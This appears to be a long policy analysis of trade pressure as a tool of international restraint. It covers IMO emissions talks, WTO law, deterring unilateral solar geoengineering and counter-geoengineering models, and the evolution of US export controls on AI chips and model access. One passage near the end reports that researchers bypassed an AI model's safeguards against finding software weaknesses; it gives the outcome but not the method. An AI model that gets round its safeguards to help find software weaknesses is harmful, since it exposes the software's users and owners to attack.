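The one-year delay has become much longer. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework. The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the draft survived the spring session unchanged. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reports that in September observers thought at least two thirds of states still supported a central system of charges and rewards. But talks in November again failed to produce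 an agreed text, and the IMO used 4 December, the day it had reserved for the vote, for ordinary committee business.

In *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, Schuler (2026) reported on 3 December that governments were about to extend negotiations into 2027 and reopen the emissions targets. The rules would then take effect in 2029 instead of 2027, though the committee was not due to approve its report until the next day. The American threats cannot explain all of this. Since the first vote, conflicts had disrupted oil supplies and made governments more concerned about energy, and 107 shipping organisations had asked for an alternative to the original framework.

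The same method could work against a limit on geoengineering. A large state that wanted to stay free to cool the planet could threaten governments before they agreed on a cap, when each could avoid the penalty just by abstaining.

### What trade law allows

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the main treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It generally forbids members to ban imports, raise tariffs above the rates they have promised, or treat one member's goods worse than another's. Article XX allows exceptions, including for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health" and measures related to conserving natural resources that can run out. Under the article's introduction, even a measure that fits an exception must not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protection for domestic firms.

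The leading case concerned shrimp imports. Shrimp trawlers drown sea turtles unless their nets contain a device that lets the turtles escape. The United States required its own boats to use the device, and under a 1989 law it banned shrimp from countries without similar protection. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest court, accepted the purpose of the ban. It found that turtles were a natural resource that could run out, that these species migrated through American waters, and that the ban was closely related to protecting them. But it also found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. American officials had demanded essentially the same programme everywhere, even where a different one would have worked as well. They had negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four that complained,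 and had given some Caribbean countries three years to adjust but other countries only four months.

The United States kept the ban but applied it differently. It began to accept comparably effective programmes and tried to negotiate a turtle agreement with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia objected that the ban was still illegal, but the Appellate Body upheld it in 2001. A country may therefore condition access to its market on how foreigners produce a good, provided that it is flexible and has made a real effort to negotiate. The Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-members that meet its limits fits this reasoning well.

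### Why a tariff on unrelated goods is harder to justify

If the United States had taxed Thai shirts to protect turtles, the tariff could have worked only by putting pressure on the Thai government, because making shirts does not harm turtles. Such a tax would be hard to defend as closely related to conservation. The exception for natural resources also requires matching restrictions at home. American shrimpers had to use the escape device, but American shirtmakers would have faced no comparable rule. Nor could a Thai shirtmaker have avoided the tariff by changing how it worked, whereas a shrimp exporter could at least press for better nets.

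A WTO panel reasoned similarly in 2020 when it ruled against American tariffs on a wide range of Chinese goods. The United States had defended the tariffs under another part of Article XX as necessary to protect public morals against the theft of technology. The panel found that the United States had not adequately explained how taxing those particular goods served that purpose.

Article XXI offers a different defence. It lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, including in a war "or other emergency in international relations". That action could include restrictions on unrelated goods. The United States maintains that each country may judge for itself when the exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a panel decided that it could check whether an emergency existed, and it accepted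 that one did. In 2022, another panel found no such emergency behind American tariffs on steel and aluminium. A dispute over fishing nets would probably not qualify, but a serious international crisis over some other harm might.

Losing a WTO case now has limited consequences. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so a losing government can leave a case unresolved by appealing. Trade law still affects what other countries regard as fair, which matters to a coalition that needs partners and wants to discourage retaliation.

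The general law of state responsibility allows a wider choice of goods. If one state breaks international law and injures another, the injured state may respond with countermeasures, suspending obligations that it owes to the offender. These obligations can concern a different subject from the breach. But the injured state must first offer to negotiate and ask the offender to stop, keep its response in proportion to the injury, and end it once the offender complies. It may threaten countermeasures in advance but cannot impose them until the breach has happened. The law is unsettled on whether states that have suffered no special injury may also take countermeasures.

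The injured state also has to identify an obligation that the offender has broken. For environmental damage, this would often be the duty not to harm other states' territory or areas beyond any state's control. *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* (Gupta, Biermann and colleagues, 2024) points out that this duty binds states even if they have not joined a specific treaty. But the duty usually requires only proper care, so damage alone does not prove a breach.

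Even a lawful countermeasure might not excuse a breach of WTO rules. In 2006 Mexico argued that its tax, which fell mainly on drinks sweetened with American corn syrup, was a way to make the United States honour another trade agreement. The Appellate Body rejected the defence, partly because accepting it would have required the WTO to decide whether the United States had broken a treaty over which the WTO had no authority. A government that taxes unrelated goods in response to environmental harm would probably face the same objection.

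## Could trade pressure stop a country from starting solar geoengineering alone?

Trade pressure could probably stop India or Brazil from starting a programme alone, but it is much less likely to stop the United States or China. In every case it would work better before the first flights than after years of them, when a sudden halt could hurt the countries that had demanded it.

### Which countries could keep a programme going?

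According to Horton and colleagues, a country that wanted to cool the planet by 1°C by the middle of the century would have to build a hundred or more specialised aircraft and keep them flying without interruption. SRM360 names ten countries with the necessary aerospace industry: Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. These countries would also need airfields in both hemispheres, because cooling only one would shift the tropical rain belt towards the warmer one, and parts of the tropics could lose much of their rainfall.

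China and India lie entirely north of the equator, so unless they were willing to fly much further, they would need a country in the Southern Hemisphere to host some of the aircraft. Other governments could threaten the host, which would probably be smaller, more dependent on trade and less eager for the cooling.

The deployer would also have to withstand opposition, and SRM360 argues that only the United States and China could. Horton and colleagues expect the likelihood of a large programme to depend strongly on how far those two countries agree about it. If both opposed it, a third country that went ahead would risk losing its two most important markets. If one of them deployed, the other would have to lead the retaliation. On the earlier rough estimate, even a complete loss of trade would cost such a large economy only about 2 per cent of its income. The two countries have also put tariffs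 on each other's goods over other disputes, which leaves less trade that they could threaten to cut off.

India is the hardest case to judge. It suffers badly from heat, so it may gain more from cooling than the other nine countries. But it buys most of its jet engines abroad, and it could not easily replace both the American and Chinese markets. A joint threat from the United States and China would probably deter an Indian government, unless a disaster had convinced it that waiting was worse than any sanctions.

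### What could other countries withhold?

They could not realistically withhold sulphur. The world produces roughly 80 million tonnes of it a year, mostly as a by-product of refining oil and gas, and uses most of it to make fertiliser. Cooling the planet by one degree might take several million tonnes. All ten countries have refineries, and a sulphur embargo would hurt farmers before it affected a geoengineering programme.

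The aircraft, which do not yet exist, are a better target. Designing a new aircraft usually takes most of a decade, and the engines are especially difficult because they have to run for long periods in very thin air. American, British and French companies make most of the world's large civil engines. Even China's new airliner, the C919, uses engines from a joint venture between General Electric and the French company Safran. The United States suspended sales of those engines to China for several weeks in 2025.

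A refusal to sell engines could therefore delay deployment by India or Brazil for years. It would delay China less, because China already makes engines for its military transport planes, and a hundred aircraft would need only a few hundred of them. The United States could build everything itself. Export controls work best against countries that are also fairly easy to punish, so other governments would have to rely mainly on punishment to deter China or the United States.

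### How soon would other countries know?

Other states would probably know about the programme years before it had any effect on the climate, because a government could hardly hide the design, testing and production of a hundred unusual aircraft. Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, imagine a government announcing that it is about to start. They expect other states to impose sanctions "if time permitted" before considering force. If the government first has to build the fleet, there should be plenty of time for sanctions.

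Proving harm would take much longer. Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026) note in *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* that natural swings in regional climate can exceed the effect of the particles for years or decades. A government that threatened tariffs if a foreign programme damaged its harvests might wait decades for convincing evidence. It would do better to tie the threat to something it can observe quickly, such as the number of flights or the tonnes released.

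Attribution would be hardest if several countries were already spraying with permission and one of them quietly exceeded its share. *From Particles to Policy* proposes measuring the reflective layer directly to see whether the total is too high, and sampling marked particles to find out who is responsible. Most of its authors work for Stardust Labs, which is developing such particles, so they have a commercial reason to prefer this solution. If a country used ordinary sulphur, sampling could show that the material was not from an authorised source, but not which country had released it.

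### Termination shock

Termination shock is the rapid warming that would follow a sudden stop. *From Particles to Policy* estimates that the particles' masking effect would disappear within one to three years. De Bolle and Kolemen (2024), in *Counter-Geoengineering*, cite an estimate that temperatures could then rise up to 20 times faster than they do today if the programme had been masking a great deal of warming.

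The danger of a sudden stop therefore depends on how long the programme has run. According to Martin and Moore, the plan that Smith and Wagner costed would lower temperatures by 0.25°C a decade compared with no programme. After two years it would be masking about 0.05°C of warming, and a sudden stop would hardly matter. The masked warming would reach nearly 0.4°C after 15 years and a full degree after 40. If most of that degree came back within a decade, the extra warming alone would be about four times as fast as today's warming.

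Other countries could demand an immediate halt without much risk to themselves for only a few years after the first flights. After that they would have to ask for a gradual reduction. Northland might, for instance, remove a tenth of its tariffs each year that Southland cut its releases by a tenth. Unlike a threat made before deployment, this would require both governments to keep to an arrangement for a decade, through several elections.

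Export controls become riskier as a programme matures. Refusing to sell engines to a country that has no fleet only keeps it from starting. If the country has been flying a fleet for 30 years, refusing to sell it spare parts could ground the aircraft and cause the rapid warming that follows a sudden stop. Financial sanctions could have the same effect if they prevented the operator from paying its suppliers. Governments that imposed sanctions late would probably have to exempt the programme and rely on tariffs that hurt the rest of the country's economy.

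A deploying government could expand its programme quickly so that others would soon be afraid to stop it. Martin and Moore suggest that even a country too small to sustain a programme might start one, expecting others to take it over rather than suffer the rapid warming that would follow if it stopped. But at 0.25°C a decade, the programme would have to run for many years before others felt obliged to continue it, and they are unlikely to give a small country that much time.

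### Is fear of retaliation already restraining governments?

Weitzman's free-driver model implies that the country that wants the most cooling will go ahead. Martin and Moore think international law would do little to stop it. A 1977 treaty bans using environmental changes as a weapon, but a government trying to cool the planet would have no hostile purpose. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity advised governments to wait until scientists had studied the risks, but their advice is not binding and the United States is not a member. States also have a general duty to assess the danger of such activities and consult those who may be harmed. But a country that lost its monsoon rains would struggle to prove in court that a particular programme had caused the loss.

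Horton argued in 2011 that the danger of unilateral action is largely a myth. As Martin and Moore summarise his argument, countries have no basic conflict of interest over geoengineering and mainly need to coordinate. If two countries ran separate programmes without consulting each other, both would get the wrong result, so each does better by cooperating. In his later article for SRM360, he relied more on the fear of punishment.

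Martin and Moore reply that the argument from coordination assumes everyone wants some cooling. If many countries want none, those that do have a strong reason to act alone. This answers Horton's earlier argument well, but his later one less well, because Martin and Moore also warn that other states might see a unilateral programme as a threat to their security and attack it. If the risk of war is as serious as they believe, a government considering deployment should see it too. An Indian government, for example, would surely think hard before starting a programme that China expected to disrupt its rainfall. Their position makes most sense if leaders under pressure misjudge how others will respond, as has often happened before wars.

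No state is known to have deployed solar geoengineering, but this is weak evidence about whether trade pressure works. Nobody has the aircraft, so even the most determined government could not have started a large programme yet. Fear of retaliation can't explain much of the restraint so far, because no government has publicly threatened to retaliate. The United States and China could both afford to build a fleet, and it is somewhat more informative that neither has begun. The simplest explanation is that their governments don't yet think the cooling would be worth the cost and the risk. If so, their restraint could end as the planet warms, regardless of what other countries threaten.

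Horton and colleagues looked for evidence in the Cold War, when governments argued over several activities that could harm areas shared by everyone. One was atmospheric nuclear testing, which, like solar geoengineering, spread material around the world without other countries' consent. The United States and the Soviet Union conducted hundreds of tests despite widespread protests, and stopped only after agreeing to do so in 1963. France continued testing in the South Pacific. Australian trade unions boycotted French goods in 1973, and France moved its tests underground after 1974. The boycott may have contributed, but France gave up little because it could still test its weapons. On this evidence, the superpowers could restrain each other, while smaller countries had some influence over a middle-sized power that had an alternative to atmospheric testing.

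Better evidence would come from a country that had the aircraft and was losing many lives or harvests to heat. If it decided against deployment after other governments announced a penalty, and its officials gave the penalty as a reason, Horton's view would look much stronger.

### Could other countries cancel the cooling instead?

*Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) examines a more direct response, counter-geoengineering. A country could release something that warms the planet, such as a powerful greenhouse gas, or try to remove the particles, perhaps by making them clump together and fall. Parker and colleagues thought that sanctions might deter small states but that there might be few ways to stop a powerful one. Counter-geoengineering does not depend on the deployer's need for trade. If Southland knows that Northland will cancel any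 cooling, Southland would gain nothing by paying for deployment, however large its economy is.

The threat is credible only if Northland would rather cancel the cooling than live with it. The method therefore has to be cheap compared with the harm Northland expects, and it must not have terrible side effects. Its effects should also fade at least as quickly as the particles do. Sulphur hexafluoride, an extremely strong greenhouse gas, would not meet this condition because it stays in the atmosphere for more than 3,000 years, so it would keep warming the planet long after Southland had given up.

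De Bolle and Kolemen argue that Russia could already cancel a modest programme by releasing about a quarter of its natural gas. Natural gas is mostly methane, which traps far more heat than carbon dioxide in the short term. But methane lasts about 12 years and the particles only one or two, so the methane would not fade quickly enough. Russia would also lose gas it could sell. The proposal shows that a large gas producer could do a lot of damage, but releasing gas would be an expensive and clumsy way to control the temperature.

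What happens when both sides can intervene? In *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements*, Niklas Lehmann imagines a hot country that wants to change the temperature by −2 and a cold one that wants to change it by +1. Each country's loss is

(preferred change − actual change)² + z × (h² + c²),

where h and c are the two countries' interventions and z measures how risky they think geoengineering is. If z is 1 and they don't cooperate, the hot country chooses −5/3 and the cold one chooses +4/3. After all this effort, the temperature changes by only −1/3. They could get the same result by agreeing to cool by 1/6 each. Lehmann's formula gives these losses:

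| | Hot country's loss | Cold country's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intervenes | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| They work against each other | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| They agree on a change of −1/3 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Working against each other is worse for both countries than doing nothing. The hot country would prefer the agreement, and the cold one a moratorium, in which neither intervenes. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Once countries can cancel each other's cooling, the free driver can no longer set the temperature alone, but the result may be a joint programme, a moratorium or a "climate clash" in which each side keeps escalating. The outcome depends largely on how much the countries' preferred temperatures differ. A moratorium isn't always better than letting the free driver act, because if climate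 damage is severe enough, too much cooling may be better than none.

Lehmann also found that agreements become less stable when countries think geoengineering is riskier. In his model, the only punishment for breaking an agreement is that countries go back to working against each other, and they do less of that when they see more risk. When z is 1, a country that breaks the agreement gains 1.125 at first and then loses 4.5 in every later round. When z is 3, it gains 0.56 and then loses 1.5. The gain halves but the loss falls by two thirds, so the lowest discount factor at which the agreement holds rises from 0.20 to 0.27.

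The effect is fairly small. In Lehmann's model the required discount factor is z/(3z + 2), which never exceeds one third, and most governments have a yearly discount factor higher than that. The effect matters mainly when the response is slow. If a government has a yearly discount factor of 0.8 and expects others to take six years to react, its discount factor for the whole delay is only 0.26. The agreement would then survive if z were 1 but not if it were 3. Lehmann calls the model preliminary, and it assumes that both countries see the same risk.

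Trade could provide the punishment that is missing when every country fears geoengineering. A tariff hurts the deployer equally whether z is high or low, and countries that fear the particles should be more willing to accept a trade war. In the example where z is 3, an extra trade loss of 1 in each later round would lower the required discount factor from 0.27 to 0.18. Governments can also impose tariffs today, and can adjust or remove them without leaving anything in the atmosphere. Counter-geoengineering might have more effect on a superpower, but no country has developed it, and its side effects would affect everyone else.

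### What if a company does it?

A company could not cool the planet by itself at present costs. Stardust, an Israeli-American start-up and the best-funded developer, reportedly raised $60 million in 2025, about 0.3 per cent of the estimated annual cost of one degree of cooling. In *From Particles to Policy*, published in May 2026, Stardust's researchers call deployment premature and say that a unilateral programme would be unlikely to last. Waxman and colleagues, who also work for Stardust, say that governments should set the rules and decide whether to deploy. But they also say that reflecting sunlight may be the only way to limit warming in the coming decades, and that the method could be ready within ten years. Stardust hopes to sell to governments, so it has good reason to make all these claims.

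Stardust could still make unilateral deployment easier by selling its technology to a government that would otherwise need years to develop it. Engineered particles from a single manufacturer would be much easier to control than sulphur, since Israel or the United States could forbid their export. But a determined buyer could then use sulphur instead, and if the engineered particles turned out to be safer, as Stardust hopes, the export ban would have made the programme more harmful.

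Private companies also raise the question of which state to hold responsible. A government isn't automatically responsible for everything a company does on its territory, but its duty of proper care covers private activities too. In the leading case, decided in 1941, Canada had to pay compensation because sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter in Canada had damaged land in the United States. For Stardust, the duty would fall first on the country from which the aircraft flew, and possibly also on Israel, where it has its laboratory, or on the United States if it had legal control over the business. If a government hired Stardust and directed its work, that government would be responsible for the releases as its own act.

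A trade threat should work well against a country that merely tolerates such a company. The start-up Make Sunsets released a few balloons of sulphur dioxide from Mexico in 2022, and within weeks of the news the Mexican government announced, without any foreign pressure, that it would ban such experiments. A country hosting a larger operation would gain some jobs and tax revenue, but these are worth far less than access to a major market. But a government that had hired the company to cool the planet would be as hard to deter as one with its own programme.

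## What do the controls on AI chips and models forbid, and how have they changed?

The chips that train and run advanced AI are scarce enough to withhold, unlike sulphur, and since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a licence before sending the best of them to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has revised the rules many times since. Officials have mostly defended the rules as a way to slow a rival and keep chips from its army, but they have also loosened them in exchange for concessions and money.

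### Why can the United States withhold AI chips?

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. The chips' memory comes almost entirely from two South Korean companies and one American one. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. A few American, Japanese and Dutch firms supply most of the other specialised machines, and American firms dominate the software for designing chips.

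A Chinese company that lost access to Nvidia's chips could design its own, but it would still need a factory to make them. TSMC would need American permission to take the order, and a Chinese factory could not buy ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Pakistan got around the nuclear controls by buying ordinary parts from many firms. Building an extreme ultraviolet machine that way would be much harder, because it has more than 100,000 parts and its mirrors come from a single German company. Chips also improve quickly, as did the IBM computers that the Soviet Union copied.

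### Which chips need a licence?

BIS ranks chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The H100 does about half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, so multiplying operations by bit length gives almost the same result for both. If BIS counted only operations, a chip would seem faster whenever it worked with shorter, less precise numbers.

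In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS included the second test because training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same computing power as its older A100 but a slower link, and legally sold it to China.

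BIS dropped the link test in October 2023, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this test, a buyer could have replaced one large chip with several small ones. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 250 square millimetres has a density of 8, above the limit of 5.92, so it needs a licence. For less dense chips, further controls began at a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below that threshold.

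| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence under the October 2022 test? | Licence under the October 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

TPP leaves out memory, which matters a lot for running a finished model because the processor often has to wait for data. The H20 did far less arithmetic than the H100, but its memory was faster. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains that BIS added a control on this high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The control did not cover memory already built into a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20.

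### How does American law reach a factory in Taiwan?

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs a chip with a TPP of 10,000 and asks TSMC to make it. TSMC would need a licence from BIS to deliver the chip, even though neither company is American and the chip would never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with certain American technology, and TSMC's factories depend on American machines and software. If TSMC delivered the chip without a licence, the United States could fine the company or cut off its supply of American machines. American officials thus deny chips to China partly by threatening to punish the companies that might supply them.

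TSMC may not know who will end up with a chip it makes. In 2024 it found that a chip it had made for another customer matched one in a processor from Huawei, a Chinese company it was not allowed to supply. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires factories to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless a trusted designer attests that it isn't or they have other specified evidence.

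When goods need an export licence, a company's chance of getting one depends on the review policy BIS sets. BIS refuses nearly every application under a "presumption of denial", but under "case-by-case review" it weighs each one and may approve many. The government can therefore reopen trade in a chip by changing the review policy, while still requiring a licence.

BIS also keeps a trade blacklist, the Entity List, of companies, institutes and people that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send them American goods, often even goods that others can buy freely, and BIS usually refuses. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) reports that BIS added 140 names in December 2024. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that in November 2026 it added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company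 under investigation for diverting chips to China, and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries. A listing cuts off a company's supply of American goods, and fear of being listed may make other companies more careful.

### Why did allies have to join?

The first rule, in October 2022, controlled advanced chips, the computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's summary in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Without the equipment controls, China could have bought that equipment and made its own chips.

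At first the United States restricted its own toolmakers while their Japanese and Dutch competitors could still sell to China. Under American pressure, the Netherlands had kept ASML from shipping extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, but ASML could still sell its slightly older models there. In early 2023 Japan and the Netherlands agreed to tighten their rules. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and in September the Netherlands began to require them for the more advanced of ASML's older machines. Neither government named China in its rules.

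The United States could also put pressure on its allies. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended BIS's authority over chipmaking equipment from other countries but exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands, which had comparable controls. An allied government could therefore keep its companies outside the American rule by imposing similar restrictions.

### Slowing a rival or stopping its army?

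Three weeks before the October 2022 rule, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". BIS gave a narrower reason, describing the 2022 and 2023 rules as limits on China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

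These aims overlap, because the same chip can be used to recommend products to shoppers or to help design a missile, and BIS can rarely check how a chip in China is being used. But the controls go well beyond what a ban on military use would need. According to Squire Patton Boggs, the December 2024 rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its attempt to build its own chip industry, which a government would have less reason to do if it wanted only to keep chips from the Chinese army.

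In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world. This AI Diffusion Rule let eighteen close partners buy chips fairly freely and kept the existing barriers against China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Most other countries would each have faced a national limit of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. They could have doubled that limit by signing an agreement with the United States, and data-centre operators that met American security standards could have bought more.

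The rule was partly meant to stop chips reaching China through third countries, but it would also have kept most of the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. American companies and several friendly governments objected. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration did not formally replace the rule for another eighteen months.

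### What did the United States get for selling chips to China?

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chips to China, citing the risk that they would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Three months later the administration said it would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked this to a trade deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling such chips to China.

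The administration went further in December 2025, when President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20. BIS put this into effect with the rule it announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Nvidia still needs a licence, but BIS now considers applications for the H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case instead of presuming denial.

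Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the conditions for exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, some of which protect American customers. The seller must show that its exports to China won't delay orders in the United States, and that the computing power it sends to China is less than half of what it has shipped to American customers.

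Other conditions concern security. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The buyer must have procedures to keep out forbidden users, and the seller must identify any remote users in eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer sells access to AI models, it must also promise not to transfer their weights without disclosure. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. BIS will probably still refuse sales for military or intelligence use.

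A day after the rule, President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain AI chips. It applies to two narrow ranges of TPP and memory speed, one covering the H200 and the other AMD's MI325X. Chips for American data centres are exempt. But an H200 made in Taiwan has to enter the United States for testing before it can go to China, and the government collects the tariff when it does. The tariff on a $30,000 chip is $7,500. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government taxes these chips as imports.

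Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule has security, commercial and revenue aims, which can conflict. Each H200 sold to China raises revenue and brings Nvidia business, but it also gives a Chinese company more computing power.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since October 2023, BIS has required a company based in China to get a licence for advanced chips even if it wants to install them in another country. In May 2026 it issued guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad. The rules were much less clear on whether a Chinese company could rent time on chips that somebody else owned. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries grew to meet Chinese demand for rented chips, especially after the worldwide rule was shelved.

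BIS addressed such rentals in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it released on 16 November and put into force three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give access to more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case, so this is not a complete ban.

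The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s. The January 2025 rule had treated models as advanced if their training took more than 10²⁶ operations. By a rough calculation, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to train such a model, while 30,000 could do it in a little over three months. This assumes that each H100 achieves 40 per cent of its top 16-bit speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

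A Chinese company might try to rent 700 chips in each of forty data centres. BIS would count the centres together if their operators connected them to work as one. If the centres stayed separate, training one large model across them would be very difficult. Separate centres could still run many copies of a finished model, which don't need to communicate, so the threshold probably limits training more than use.

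The rule also applies after chips are delivered. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says an operator needs a licence if it later starts providing this much computing power to a Chinese company. Operators that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. If they continue without a licence, they risk fines, criminal charges or the blacklist, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Computing power used only to recommend products or content is exempt.

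Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to almost anyone in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, which BIS considers likely transit points for smuggling. The requirement previously covered about 40 countries and Chinese companies anywhere, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). American-owned companies in the five countries are exempt if their suppliers file reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American-owned competitor in the same country can import without one, so the rule has commercial as well as security effects.

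BIS also tightened the rules for chip factories. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers based outside a group of close partners can no longer become "authorized", the status that lets a factory rely on what they say about a chip. Even Israel is outside the group. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, so the new requirements also apply to chips that never pass through the United States.

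The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from using American computing power for weapons, spying and cyberattacks. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. ("Super Intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes BIS's unusual statement about who wrote the rule as a sign of disagreement within the government.

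WilmerHale also raises doubts about the rule's legal basis. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, to give it authority over remote access. BIS now says that some of these rentals were already illegal under the 2023 rule, which covered exports "for an entity" based in China. Its earlier advice makes this interpretation hard to accept, and a data-centre operator could reasonably challenge it in court.

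Congress may tighten the controls again. Reuters reported on 26 November that lawmakers might add the Chip Security Act to the defence bill they expected to pass in December. The act would require AI chips to verify their location.

### Can a government control access to an AI model?

The January 2025 rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced AI models. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless their developers had published the weights. Someone who stole the weights would have the trained model without needing the chips used to train it. But the Trump administration never enforced this requirement, and BIS removed it in November 2026.

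By then the government had tried to control models in another way. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity. Researchers then reported a way round the safeguards meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software. On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model, including its own foreign staff. He cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

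The order restricted exports, but Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. It said the bypass had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

The order treated remote use of a model as an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls this new, since BIS had said in three earlier opinions that using software over the internet was not an export unless the user received the underlying technology or code. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that export controls are designed for things that cross a border, but people abroad can use these models while the weights stay in the United States. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

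On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, as Gold (2026) reports in *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported in *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026).

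### Could a country get more chips by limiting its use of AI?

Suppose the Chinese government promised not to deploy AI systems that could attack computer networks without human direction, and let foreign inspectors check. No American rule would give Chinese companies more chips in return, or set a penalty if China broke its promise. Deterrence by punishment requires that what a state loses depend on what it does.

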